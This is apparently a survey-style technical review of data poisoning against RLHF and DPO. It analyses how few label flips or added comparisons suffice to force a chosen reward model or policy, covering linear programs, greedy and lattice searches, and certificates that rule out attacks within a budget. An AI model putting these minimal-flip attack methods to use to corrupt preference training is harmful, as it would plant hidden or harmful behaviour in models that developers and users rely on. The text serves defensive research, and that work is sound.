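Most of the difference between RLHF and DPO in the number of comparisons needed comes from the choice of λ. In RLHF, the penalty applies to the reward weights ω. In DPO, it applies to θ − θ_ref, which is 10 times as long as ω when β = 0.1, and the penalty is proportional to the square of the length. The same λ therefore penalises the same change in reward 100 times as heavily in DPO. If λ is reduced to 0.01 for DPO, the attack again needs only four comparisons. The theorem compares the two methods under different amounts of regularisation, so it doesn't show that DPO is inherently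 more robust.

Clean data weakens the comparison further. With 10,000 clean comparisons and the original settings, κ is negative. It exceeds 1 only once the target is about 2,000 units from the reference policy.

The theory is also consistent with the experiments in which DPO was easier to poison than PPO, because it assumes that reinforcement learning always finds the best policy for the learned reward. PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy generates, so it may not find that policy.

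### Must the attack grow with the dataset?

Later papers have claimed more than the upper bounds show. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Nika and colleagues show that an attacker "needs" to add a number of pairs "scaling linearly with the original dataset". In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) cite the same work when they argue that label flips are a plausible threat because flipping labels doesn't require many new pairs.

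Nika and colleagues proved upper bounds, which show how many additions are enough, and these include a term that grows with N. They did not prove that the number of additions must grow with the dataset. Their only lower bound for a dataset that already contains clean comparisons gets smaller as N grows.

The claim is still often true, and the limit on feature length explains why. One added comparison can pull on the reward weights with a strength of at most 2. For training to settle on a reward ω, the added comparisons must cancel the clean data's pull at that point, g(ω), so the attacker needs at least ‖g(ω)‖/2 of them. If the clean data pulls away from every reward in the target region, and new clean comparisons resemble the old ones, that pull grows in proportion to N, and so does the number of comparisons the attacker needs. The argument does not cover targets that the clean data supports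 or gives no information about.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already proved a sharper lower bound for logistic regression without a weight penalty. Let ḡ be the average slope of the clean examples' loss at the target weights. An attacker can't produce exactly those weights if the ratio of added to clean examples is below

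τ = max{ω† · ḡ / 0.278, 0}.

The constant is again ξmax, because no added example can contribute more than that. The result holds even if the attacker can choose features of any size. When ω† · ḡ is negative, the threshold is zero and any positive share of poisoned data can be enough, although the attacker may need examples with very large features.

A threshold for one exact target still offers limited protection, as Lu and colleagues' experiments show. They changed the weights of a simple classifier of handwritten digits directly, which cut its accuracy from 92.4% to 21.5%. They then tried to reproduce the damaged classifier by retraining on data with poisoned images added. Their theory implies that an exact copy would require at least about 0.3 added images for each clean one. With only 0.1, the retrained classifier lost 63.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 70.9 for the one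 they were copying. An attacker who just wants a bad classifier doesn't need an exact copy. To protect a language model, a lower bound would have to cover every policy that the developer considers harmful.

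## The fewest label flips that produce a chosen reward model

Kusaka and colleagues consider an attacker who can only flip labels. They show how to calculate the fewest flips that produce a chosen reward model, provided that the developer keeps the model's underlying features frozen. Given an attack that someone else designed, the same calculation can find one that has the same effect with fewer flips.

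### The attacker and the simplification

The attacker is an annotator who sees the whole labelled dataset, knows the reward model's features and can reverse any label. The developer trains a reward model by maximum likelihood and then finds the exact best policy for it. That policy depends only on the score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the attacker needs a reward function with the right gaps. The attacker can specify this target function directly or use the one that an existing attack, such as RankPoison, would produce.

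The theory simplifies the labels to probabilities. Let p_i be the probability that an annotator marks the first answer in pair i as better, and let p be the vector of all N probabilities. In the theory, the attacker can set each p_i to any number between 0 and 1, and the developer minimises the expected loss under those probabilities. A real attacker has fewer options, because if m people label each pair, p_i has to be a multiple of 1/m. With one label per pair, it is either 0 or 1. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes in p, and multiplying it by m gives the number of flipped labels.

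### Different labels, same reward model

If developers train only the reward model's last layer, the score has the linear form that Nika and colleagues use, r(x, y) = ω · φ(x, y), with d fixed features and weights ω. Let v_i be the feature difference of pair i. The expected loss is then

L(ω) = −Σ [p_i log σ(ω · v_i) + (1 − p_i) log σ(−ω · v_i)].

Since log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, this simplifies to

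L(ω) = −ω · Σ p_i v_i − Σ log σ(−ω · v_i).

The labels affect the loss only through the sum Σ p_i v_i in its first term. This sum equals Φp, where Φ is the matrix whose columns are the N feature differences, and it has only d entries. Two sets of labels with the same Φp therefore give the same loss for every choice of weights, so training on either produces the same reward model.

The reverse also holds. At the trained weights the slope of the loss is zero, which means that

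Φp = Φσ(Φᵀω),

where σ(Φᵀω) lists the probabilities that the reward model predicts for the N pairs. A given reward model is thus compatible with only one value of Φp. Kusaka and colleagues derive their result from this slope condition. The argument from the loss itself goes slightly further, because it still works if the developer penalises large weights, or stops training early after steps that each use the whole dataset.

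The theory's one assumption about the data is that every feature difference the reward model could be given is a linear combination of the differences in the dataset. Otherwise, two reward models could give the same results on all the training pairs but different results on new answers. The assumption normally holds when there are more pairs than features.

Flipping a label changes the gradient of the loss by v_i whatever the reward model's weights are, whereas an added comparison changes it less as the model fits that comparison better. Because a flip's effect is constant, the minimum number of flips is easier to calculate.

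### Eight flips instead of 24

Suppose that a reward model has a single feature, flattery, and that its dataset has four pairs. The first answer is more flattering by 3 in one pair and by 1 in each of the other three. Ten annotators label every pair, and nine of the ten prefer the first answer, so Φp = 0.9 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 5.4. The trained weight solves

3σ(3ω) + 3σ(ω) = 5.4,

which gives ω ≈ 1.46. With this weight, the reward model predicts that 99% of people will choose the first answer in the large pair and 81% in the small ones. A single weight can't match the observed 90% in both.

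The attacker wants a weight of 0, so that flattery no longer affects the score. The reward model would then predict 50% for every pair, and Φp would be 0.5 × 6 = 3. The attacker therefore has to lower Φp by 2.4. Each flip from the first answer to the second lowers Φp by 0.3 on the large pair and by 0.1 on a small one.

An attacker can produce the chosen reward model by flipping eight labels on each of the three small pairs, 24 flips in all. Only one annotator in ten then appears to prefer the first answer in those pairs, and Φp = 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 3, as required. Flipping eight labels on the large pair alone produces the same reward model, because Φp = 3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3. No attack can use fewer than eight flips, because Φp must fall by 2.4 and a single flip lowers it by at most 0.3.

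### The cheapest attack as a linear program

With thousands of features, nobody can find the cheapest attack by inspection, but a computer can. Let p₀ be the clean label probabilities and δ the change that some known attack makes to them. Theorem 1 states that the cheapest change ζ with the same effect is the solution to

minimise Σ|ζ_i| subject to Φζ = Φδ and 0 ≤ p₀ + ζ ≤ 1.

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global. It becomes a linear program if the attacker writes each ζ_i as a nonnegative increase minus a nonnegative decrease and minimises the total of these increases and decreases. A solution always exists because the known attack satisfies the conditions. An attacker who starts from a target reward function can use that function's predicted probabilities as the known attack's labels.

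*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) introduced the general method, which replaces the learner's training run with the conditions that its result must satisfy. This removes the two-level problem that Wu and colleagues faced. Mei and Zhu left attacks on labels for future work because labels are discrete. Letting the attacker set probabilities avoids that difficulty.

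Mei and Zhu also showed that the best attack depends on how cost is measured. In one of their examples, a line is fitted to a century of records of how many days a lake was frozen each year, and an attacker wants to alter the records so that the line no longer shows warming. The best attack changes the figure for a single year if the attacker minimises the total absolute change, but spreads small changes over many years if the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes. The eight flips on the large pair are like the change to a single year in that they concentrate the attack in one place, although a pair has a limited number of labels to flip.

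When the linear program has many pairs, it always has an optimal solution that changes at most d of them partially and either leaves each of the others alone or pushes its probability to 0 or 1. This solution is often not close to a list of whole flips. Suppose there are 70,000 pairs with one label each, d = 4,096 features, and a known attack that flips 5% of the labels, or 3,500. The limit on partial changes is higher than the total number of flips, so every change in the optimal solution could be a fraction of a label. Kusaka and colleagues round each probability to the nearest value that the attacker can produce, and the resulting reward model misses the target by some margin. Requiring whole flips from the start makes the problem much harder. For DPO with a log-linear policy, even deciding whether any set of flips reaches the target is NP-hard, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning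 Attack on Offline RLHF*.

### What the projection measures

A solver gives the minimum cost for one dataset and one target, but no indication of what makes it high or low. The bounds in Theorems 2 and 3 are more informative. Both rely on the matrix Φ†Φ, where Φ† is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of Φ, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. (The dagger does not mark a target here.)

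Part of any label change δ has no effect on the reward model, because its contributions to Φp cancel out. Multiplying δ by Φ†Φ removes that part. Of all the changes with the same effect on the reward model as δ, the result, q = Φ†Φδ, has the smallest sum of squares. Each feature gives a list of N differences, one for each pair, and Φ†Φ projects δ onto the space that these lists span. That space has at most d dimensions, however many pairs there are.

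According to Theorem 2, the minimum cost is at least

Σq_i² / max|q_i|.

Kusaka and colleagues prove this with the dual of the optimisation problem, but a shorter argument also works. Every change ζ with the same effect as δ has the same projection q, so Σq_iζ_i = Σq_i². The left-hand side is at most max|q_i| times Σ|ζ_i|, and Σ|ζ_i| is the cost of ζ. Dividing by max|q_i| gives the bound.

In the four-pair example, the known attack lowers the probabilities of the small pairs by 0.8 each, so Φδ = −2.4. The squares of the feature differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the projection is

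q = (−2.4 / 12) × (3, 1, 1, 1) = (−0.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2).

With ten annotators, this means six flips on the large pair and two on each of the small ones, or 12 in total. The lower bound is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, or eight flips, so the attack on the large pair uses the fewest flips possible. The projection needs more because it minimises the sum of squared changes, which spreads the change across the pairs.

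The projection is itself an attack only if all the resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1. When some don't, Theorem 3 mixes the projection with the known attack. Let a be the furthest that any projected probability falls outside the range, and let b be the smallest distance between any of the known attack's probabilities and the nearer end of the range. The mixture

(b q + a δ) / (a + b)

then stays within the range. The minimum cost is at most that of the mixture or of the known attack, whichever is lower.

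Now suppose the attacker has a more ambitious target, a weight of −1.46, so that the reward model penalises flattery as much as it used to reward it. The known attack achieves this by flipping eight labels on each of the four pairs, 32 in all. The projection requires 12 flips on the large pair, which is impossible because only nine annotators preferred the first answer. Here a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the mixture is a quarter projection and three-quarters known attack. It flips nine labels on the large pair and seven on each small one, 30 in all.

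| Target weight | Known attack | Upper bound | Minimum | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| −1.46 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 16 |

For the second target, 30 is also the true minimum. Flips on the large pair can supply only 2.7 of the required fall of 4.8, and the remaining 2.1 takes 21 flips on the small pairs. The lower bound is about half the minimum because it ignores the limits on the probabilities. Kusaka and colleagues call the bounds tight in the sense that the bounds coincide for some label changes. In their simulations, the projection typically required three to four times as many flips as the lower bound.

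When each pair has a single label, as in Anthropic's data, the upper bound in Theorem 3 seldom guarantees that an attacker can flip fewer labels than the known attack does. All the known attack's probabilities are then 0 or 1, so b = 0, and the mixture reduces to the known attack if any projected probability is below 0 or above 1. In a large dataset, at least one nearly always will be. The linear program may still find an attack that needs fewer flips.

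Kusaka and colleagues suggest that developers use the lower bound to work out which reward functions an untrusted annotator with k labels could produce. The resulting list would include every reachable reward function, but also many unreachable ones, partly because the bound assumes the annotator can choose which k labels to change. The bound also applies to only one exact target at a time, like the threshold Lu and colleagues proved for added examples.

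### Does more data make attacks cheaper?

The condition Φζ = Φδ consists of d equations in N unknowns, so the attacker can change the labels in at least N − d independent directions without affecting the reward model. With 160,000 pairs and 4,096 features, there are about 156,000 such directions in which to look for an attack with fewer flips. If there are no more pairs than features, and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, no such direction exists, and only the known attack produces the chosen reward model. Kusaka and colleagues therefore expect the largest reduction in flips when pairs greatly outnumber features.

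A rough calculation indicates the size of the savings. Suppose each pair has one label, the known attack flips a random 10% of them, and the feature differences point in random directions. The squared length of δ is then 0.1N. Projecting δ onto d dimensions keeps a share d/N of this on average, leaving 0.1d. If the entries of the projection follow a bell curve, their absolute values add up to about 0.25√(dN), which is less than the known attack's 0.1N flips once N exceeds about 6.4d. This calculation ignores the limits on the probabilities, but it agrees fairly well with the simulations, where savings appeared with about five times as many pairs as features.

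With 4,096 features, the projection of a random attack on 160,000 pairs needs about 6,500 flips, compared with 16,000 for the attack itself. With 1.6 million pairs, the figures are about 20,000 and 160,000. The projected attack needs more flips in the larger dataset, but a smaller share of the labels (1.3% instead of 4%).

Random flips, however, are easy to reproduce with fewer flips, because most of their effects cancel out and they hardly change the reward model. An attacker with a definite aim wastes fewer flips. If the target reward function stays the same and new pairs resemble the old ones, the required change Φδ grows in proportion to N, and in the long run so does the minimum number of flips. Extra data therefore lowers the share of labels that the attacker must flip only down to a floor, which depends on the target. In the simulations, the reduction in flips grew more slowly with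 N for an attack modelled on RankPoison than for random flips. More data per feature thus lets an optimised attack use fewer flips than a careless one, but this doesn't mean that collecting more comparisons makes a developer easier to attack.

Some developers now have many preference pairs per feature. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 26 million curated preference pairs for reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. For a model with 4,096 features in its last layer, that would be more than 6,000 pairs per feature.

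### Why richer features raise the cost

Each feature adds an equation that the attacker's labels must satisfy. By Proposition 4, adding features can therefore never lower the minimum number of label flips needed to produce a given target reward function, and may raise it.

Suppose the reward model in the four-pair example gains a second feature, which differs by 1 in the large pair and by 0 in the others. For both weights to be 0, the flattery total in Φp still has to fall to 3, and the second feature requires a probability of exactly 0.5 on the large pair. Reaching 0.5 takes four flips, which lower the flattery total by 1.2. The remaining 1.2 has to come from the small pairs, which takes 12 flips. The attack therefore takes 16 flips instead of eight.

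The old attack with eight flips on the large pair no longer works, because the reward model can fit that pair separately, with a weight of about 2.2 for flattery and −8.8 for the new feature. The original attack on the small pairs fails too. Two sets of labels that gave the same reward model with one feature give quite different ones with two.

Kusaka and colleagues take this as a sign that models with more features are more robust to label flips. The proposition supports this only when the richer features can reproduce all the differences that the poorer ones record. That need not be true of two separately trained language models, even if one has far more features. Even when it is true, the proposition shows only that the same target takes at least as many flips, and richer features also let an attacker aim for new targets. For example, a reward model can't learn to favour harmful answers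 when a trigger is present unless its features register the trigger.

### When training changes the features too

Frozen features occur in practice, though not always in the form the theory assumes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, freeze a language model and train linear scoring layers on top of it, but they first adapt the language model to 95,017 preference pairs, so flipped labels could have altered the features before they were frozen. The scoring layers use at least 30,720 features and learn from scores on only 9,400 pairs. If they learned from preference labels instead, an attacker would probably have no free directions to exploit. *OR Else* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from preference labels, with 8,000 pairs and 2,048 frozen features. But its trainable part has a hidden layer, so the score is a nonlinear function of the features, and two sets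 of labels with the same Φp may produce different reward models.

When a developer trains the whole network, several reward functions may fit the labels equally well. The starting weights and the training algorithm determine which one the developer gets, so the attacker can't be sure of success even with full control of the labels. Kusaka and colleagues therefore relax the definition of success they used for frozen features, which required every reward function that minimised the loss to lead to the target policy. The target reward function now only has to be one of those that minimise the loss. A lower bound on the number of label flips needed for this easier task also holds for an attacker who wants certainty.

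They then let the attacker pick whichever features make the attack cheapest, as long as the target reward function can be written in terms of them. By Proposition 5, the resulting minimum is no higher than the frozen-feature cost calculated with the target reward model's own features. Theorem 6 gives the worst case for the developer. If s_i is the score gap in pair i under the target reward function, the cost is at least the solution to

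minimise Σ|ζ_i| subject to Σs_iζ_i = Σs_iδ_i and 0 ≤ p₀ + ζ ≤ 1.

The d equations have become one, as if the network had collapsed all its features into a single feature, the target score. The problem therefore has the same form as the four-pair example. The attacker can solve it without knowing the network's features, using only the scores they want the network to give.

Kusaka and colleagues warn that this bound is too pessimistic for the developer. Training may reach a different solution that fits equally well, or end before it reaches the best one, and a real network may not be able to collapse its features in the required way.

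The four-pair example shows another weakness. If the target is a reward model that scores all answers equally, every s_i is 0, so the single equation becomes 0 = 0 and the bound is zero flips. A network with identical features for every answer would give equal scores if the developer trained only its last layer. But training the features as well would let it fit the annotators' nine-to-one majorities, reducing the average loss per label from 0.69 to about 0.33. Equal scores therefore do not minimise the loss on the clean labels, and the target fails even the relaxed definition of success.

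A reward function that minimises the loss over all possible features must also minimise it with its own features held fixed. The attacker's labels therefore still have to satisfy all d equations for the target's own features, and possibly others. The true minimum number of flips is at least the number needed with frozen features, whereas Proposition 5 makes it appear to be at most that number. Theorem 6 remains a valid lower bound, but Proposition 5 does not show that training the features reduces the number of flips an attack needs.

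Attacking a more flexible network may even take more label flips. A network flexible enough to fit each of the four pairs separately would give equal scores only if the annotators were split five to five on every pair. That takes four flips per pair, or 16 in total, twice the minimum for a single frozen feature. Real networks fall in between, since they share features across pairs but can also learn exceptions. When the developer trains the whole network, Kusaka and colleagues solve the linear program with the features as they were before training. No theorem guarantees that the labels with fewer flips will then have the same effect as the original attack, so this version of the method has to be tested by experiment.

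## Counting whole label flips against direct preference optimisation

When each pair has one label, an attacker can only flip it entirely or leave it alone. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies the minimum number of flips needed under this restriction to make DPO produce a chosen policy. The policies are log-linear, like those of Nika and colleagues, with weights θ and d fixed features that form a vector of length at most 1. The attacker sees the whole dataset and knows the features.

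### A flip always shifts the gradient by the same amount

Let v be the winner's features minus the loser's in one pair. Under a log-linear policy, the winner's lead in implicit reward is

t = β v · (θ − θ_ref),

where θ_ref holds the reference policy's weights. The pair adds −log σ(t) to the DPO loss, and the gradient of that term is −βσ(−t)v. Reversing the label changes the term to −log σ(−t) and its gradient to βσ(t)v. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

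βσ(t)v + βσ(−t)v = βv,

because σ(t) and σ(−t) add up to 1. The current weights θ have dropped out.

Flipping a label removes one term from the gradient and adds another in the opposite direction, and their combined effect on the gradient is the same however large the winner's lead is. Flips can still move the finished policy by different amounts, because that also depends on how strongly the other comparisons constrain the weights.

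Suppose the developer minimises the total loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖². This objective has a single minimum, the only point where its gradient is zero. Let θ† be the target policy's weights and g† the gradient of the clean objective there, which measures how hard the honest data and the penalty push away from the target. If the attacker flips the set of pairs F, training ends exactly at the target when

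Σ βv_i = −g†, summed over the pairs in F.

The attacker has N fixed vectors and wants the smallest subset that adds up to a required total. The equations are the same kind as in Kusaka and colleagues' linear program over label probabilities, except that each label must change completely or not at all.

With a neural network policy, flipping a label shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and this shift changes as the network learns. An attacker could still solve the equation at the target weights, but this would only make the gradient zero there, and training might settle at different weights.

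### A near miss can be good enough

An attacker rarely needs to match the target policy exactly. Suppose the flips leave a gradient of length at most ε at the target weights θ†. (This ε is a tolerance on the gradient, whereas earlier it was a distance between policies.) Let h be the least curvature of the objective in any direction, which is never below λ. The gradient grows at a rate of at least h with distance from the minimum, so the trained weights lie within ε/h of θ†. A result from Nika and colleagues then implies that the trained policy is within 2√d · ε/h of the target policy.

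With 384 features and h = 1, guaranteeing a policy distance of 0.1 requires a gradient error of at most about 0.0026. When β = 0.1, one flip can shift the gradient by up to 0.2, nearly 80 times that limit. Larger datasets usually make the requirement easier to meet because more comparisons increase the curvature.

### Why finding the flips is hard

Suppose there are five pairs and a single feature, and flipping the pairs shifts the gradient by 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14 respectively. If the required total is 0.16, the attacker can flip the second and fourth pairs, or the first three. If it is 0.15, no set of flips works, though flipping the fifth pair alone gives 0.14. A target close to the clean policy normally has a small g†, but it can still be unreachable.

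Checking every subset is feasible with five pairs but not with thousands. The paper states, without proof, that deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard. This is true even with one feature, because that case is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-hard problem, and with a weight penalty every required total corresponds to some target policy. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

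This hardness offers a developer little protection. It concerns the worst case, and the problem may be easy for a particular dataset. It also largely concerns exact answers. With one feature, a computer can quickly find a set of flips that comes within a modest tolerance of the total, if one exists. Many features make the search harder, but an attacker can settle for more flips than the minimum or for a slightly different harmful policy. A developer who wants to be sure that nobody can reach a given target must still solve the hard problem, because they have to rule out every set of flips.

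### At least 100 flips

A developer can nevertheless prove that small attacks will fail. The number of flips must be at least

(‖g†‖ − ε) / (2β).

A feature difference has length at most 2, so K flips shift the gradient by at most 2βK. A successful attack must shift it by at least ‖g†‖ − ε, so 2βK ≥ ‖g†‖ − ε.

With β = 0.1, ‖g†‖ = 20 and ε = 0, the attacker needs at least 20 / 0.2 = 100 flips. 100 flips would suffice only if the dataset had 100 pairs whose feature differences had the maximum length and pointed exactly in the required direction. If the best available differences had length 1 and were 60 degrees off, each flip would contribute 0.05, and the attacker would need at least 400 flips.

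A factor of β appears both in the effect of each flip and in every clean comparison's contribution to g†, so apart from the weight penalty, it cancels and β affects the bound only through the leads t. The paper points out that a smaller β makes each flip weaker against a fixed g†, which would protect the developer, but g† itself depends on β. The bound is therefore compatible with the finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that models were easier to poison when β was low.

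### Ruling out every attack within a budget

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also gives two certificates that take account of how the shifts are arranged. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the N shifts βv_i, and let ‖V‖ be its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. No attack with K flips can succeed if

‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖.

The reason is that a list of K ones and N − K zeros has length √K. The other certificate uses the length B of the longest shift and the coherence c, the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, of the angle between any two shifts. No attack with K flips can succeed if

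(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² · [K + cK(K − 1)].

Shifts that point in different directions partly cancel, so a low coherence limits what K of them can achieve together.

In the example with 100 flips, B is at most 0.2. The researchers measured coherences of 0.263 and 0.807 on samples of real preference data. The lower value raises the minimum from 100 flips to 194, but the higher one raises it only to 112. If ‖V‖ were 1, the first certificate would require at least 400 flips. Coherence is a fragile measure because two identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset bring it to 1 and the minimum back to 100. The safety data that Wu and colleagues attacked contained many such duplicates.

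A simple sort rules out every attack that either certificate can. The developer calculates how far each flip would shift the gradient in the required direction, then adds up the K largest values. If the sum is below ‖g†‖ − ε, no attack with K flips can succeed. Both certificates are upper bounds on this sum, so if either is below the threshold, the sum is too.

All these guarantees concern the gradient at the target. To conclude from a large gradient there that the trained policy is far away, a developer also needs an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change. Yang and colleagues give a limit of β² per unit of distance in the weights for each comparison's gradient. If the trained weights are within a distance ρ of the target, the gradient at the target is therefore at most (Nβ² + λ)ρ, and the developer has to use that figure for ε.

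With 10,000 comparisons, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the figure is 101ρ. Ruling out every set of weights within 0.1 of the target then lowers the guaranteed minimum from 100 flips to 50. At a distance of 0.2, there is no guaranteed minimum. A failed certificate means that this method can't exclude an attack, though one may not exist.

### Two searches for planted flips

The researchers propose two ways to search for the flips. The first uses lattice reduction, which finds whole-number combinations of vectors that land near a given point. Ordinary lattice methods might use one vector three times, but a label can be flipped only once, so they add a penalty on the coefficients. They prove that no single penalty suits every dataset. If the penalty is too large, flipping nothing can look best even when one flip would reach the target exactly.

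The second method is greedy. It repeatedly flips the pair whose shift best aligns with the part of the total still missing, until that part is small or the budget runs out. It provably finds K planted flips if all shifts have the same length and the coherence is below 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.2 for three flips and 0.053 for ten.

In the tests, the researchers picked pairs to flip at random, added up their shifts and gave the method only the total. An exact solution therefore always existed, but the target was whatever policy the random flips produced. Some tests used random vectors, and others used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with features from DistilBERT.

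| Method and data | Pairs | Features | Planted flips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, random vectors | 20 | 64 | 5 | Almost all found with penalties below about 0.68, then a rapid fall |
| Lattice, Stanford data | 50 | 768 | 7 | Almost all found with penalties below about 1.32, then a rapid fall |
| Greedy, random vectors | 200 | 200 | 1 to 60 | All found up to 3 flips, then a gradual decline |
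| Greedy, Stanford data, random sample | 401 | 768 | 10 | More wrong choices as the number of flips grew |
| Greedy, Stanford data, low-coherence sample | 401 | 768 | 10 | Consistently more found, often with almost no gap after about 10 flips |

No penalty met the conditions for both of the lattice method's guarantees on either dataset. On the random vectors, sensible coefficients were guaranteed only for penalties of at least 1.69, and the minimum number of flips only for penalties below 0.68. On the Stanford data, the thresholds were 6.72 and 1.32. Small penalties still worked in practice, although the theory did not guarantee sensible coefficients for them.

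The greedy method's failures on the random sample fit the theory, since the coherence there was 0.807 and the guarantee covered a single flip. In the low-coherence sample, coherence was 0.263 and the guarantee covered two flips. The selection rule also ignores whether a shift points towards the missing total or directly away from it, so it can choose a flip that widens the gap.

These tests provide little evidence about the hard version of the problem, because none of them had more pairs than features. Under that condition, unless one shift is a combination of the others, the equations have only one solution, which ordinary linear algebra can find. There are no rival sets of flips to choose between, so the problem's NP-hardness has no effect. This reasoning does not carry over to a real preference dataset with far more pairs than features.

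The researchers also retrained DPO on 50 Stanford pairs after both methods had found all seven planted flips. The lattice search took 0.69 seconds and the greedy one 0.00014 seconds. The resulting policy was 0.224 away from the clean one, on a scale from 0 to 2, so flipping 14% of the labels had a visible effect. It was only 0.012 away from the target policy, but this distance is a weak measure of whether a method found the right flips, because it barely changed at penalties where the lattice method missed most of them. The researchers attribute this to the small training sets, on which different flips can produce similar policies.

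### A target that nobody planted

Yang and colleagues later tried the greedy method on a larger problem, with 160,000 Stanford pairs and 384 features. To set the target, they reflected the weights from clean training through the reference policy's weights. The target was therefore as far from the reference policy as the clean result, but in the opposite direction. They knew of no set of flips that would reach it.

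The attack flipped 48,000 labels, 30% of the dataset, and cancelled about 91% of the gradient at the target. Even so, the trained weights ended up only 30.7 units from the clean ones, while the target was 40.3 units away. This gap can occur when the curvature is low, because a small gradient error then permits a large error in the weights. This run had no weight penalty to raise the curvature.

Choosing the flips with a target in mind still changed the policy much more than choosing them without one. The KL divergence between the clean and poisoned policies, measured over sets of 100 candidate answers, was 0.289 for the greedy attack, 0.155 for flipping the 48,000 pairs with the longest feature differences, and 0.041 for flipping pairs at random.

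The researchers set the budget of 48,000 flips as a severe stress test, not as an estimate of the minimum. The greedy method used the whole budget because it never came close enough to its target to stop. The policy was a linear model that ranked existing answers using features from a small frozen text encoder, so the result doesn't show how many flips would change what a language model writes.

### Whole labels and fractional ones

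*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes itself as the first theoretical analysis of label flips against offline RLHF (training on comparisons collected in advance), specifically DPO with log-linear policies. The claim is doubtful when put that broadly, because Kusaka and colleagues had already claimed the first theoretical analysis of the minimal cost of such attacks in November 2025. The later paper doesn't cite them. Its contribution is narrower. It works with DPO's gradient directly, treats each label as a whole and gives certificates for a fixed budget.

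The two approaches are more useful together than either paper suggests. The linear program over probabilities allows whole flips as well as partial changes, so its minimum is a lower bound on the number of whole flips needed. If the program has no solution, no set of flips reaches the target exactly, and a developer can find this out without solving an NP-hard problem.

Rounding fractional flips to whole labels introduces a bounded error. The linear program has a solution with at most d fractional flips, and rounding changes each by at most half a label. If the features have length at most 1, each rounding shifts a linear reward model's gradient by at most 1. The total gradient error is therefore at most d, or βd for DPO, regardless of the dataset's size. Curvature normally grows with the number of comparisons, so the resulting error in the weights shrinks as the dataset grows.

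This fits the simulations by Kusaka and colleagues, who measured how much rounding changed the reward model's predicted preferences, as a fraction of the change the original attack caused. With one label per pair, this error was around 10% once the dataset was large enough, and it was smaller when several annotators labelled each pair.

For an attack with few flips, the limit on rounding error is too loose to guarantee that the attack survives rounding. With 4,096 features, the limit exceeds the total gradient shift that 2,000 flips could produce, so rounding could remove most of the effect of an attack that size. The attacker would have to search for whole flips directly, or retrain the model to find out how much of the effect remained.

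## What the cost bounds add to the experiments, and where they fail to match them

A developer could use a lower bound on attack cost to argue that a model is safe. If producing a certain harmful policy takes at least 100 flips and no annotator supplies more than 50 labels, then no single annotator can cause it. An attacker could use an upper bound in the same way. If 1,000 flips are enough and the attacker controls those 1,000 labels, the attack will work.

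Both arguments are sound for the simplified learners in the theorems, but for a real language model they depend on six assumptions. A false assumption may undermine the attacker's guarantee (the upper bound), the developer's (the lower bound), or both.

| Assumption | Attacker's guarantee if it is false | Developer's guarantee if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the clean data | Weaker | Unaffected |
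| The attacker can change labels by fractions | Weaker | Unaffected |
| The reward is linear in known features | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Training reaches the optimum | Weaker | Weaker |
| A matching reward gives a matching policy | Weaker | Weaker |
| The attacker wants one exact target | Unaffected | Lost |

### What only the attacker needs

Finding the minimum-cost attack requires the label and feature difference of every pair, so an annotator who sees only their own batch can't calculate it. The lower bounds still apply to that annotator, because they hold even for the best-informed attacker, and knowing less can't lower the cost. But limited knowledge may not weaken an attack much. When Wu and colleagues let their attacker see and change only part of the data for simulated robots and Atari games, attack success fell fairly slowly.

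The developer may not have the clean labels but can still use the bounds, because flipping a changed label again restores it. If an attacker flipped at most K labels, the reward model that honest labels would have produced is among those the developer could get by flipping at most K of the labels they received.

An attacker has to round fractional labels and may lose part of the effect, but a lower bound that allows fractions also holds for whole flips.

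### What both sides need

An experiment by Wu and colleagues on Amazon reviews comes close to testing the assumption of linearity. They trained a linear reward model and a three-layer network on features of the reviews from BERT, a small language model. The two were about equally accurate on test comparisons, at 91.5% and 92.3%, but the best attack had to flip 10% of labels to succeed completely against the linear model and only 5% against the network. A developer who calculated the number of flips needed against a linear model and then deployed the network could have overestimated it by a factor of two. The network also fitted its clean training comparisons perfectly, while the linear model got 7.7% of them wrong, so the network may simply have learned false labels more readily.

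With a neural network policy, the attacker can't be sure where training will end, even after cancelling the gradient at the target. The developer can still calculate a minimum number of flips needed for training to settle at a given set of weights, because it can settle there only if the gradient is zero. But many different sets of weights can give a network the same behaviour, and the calculation covers only one of them.

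An attacker can succeed without a guarantee, and even without the real reward model's own features. On the Atari games, the most effective gradient-based attack used a stand-in network and images compressed to 20 numbers, and it beat a version that used those features.

Training that stops early can break both guarantees. In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, poisoning a carefully selected 0.5% of pairs had almost no effect after two passes over the data but a large effect after five, so an attack that relied on full training could fail. The four-pair example, in which clean training gives flattery a weight of about 1.46, shows how the developer's guarantee could fail. If training runs to the end, an attacker who wants a weight of 0.7 needs at least three flips. If it starts from zero and happens to stop halfway, the weight can be 0.7 with no flips.

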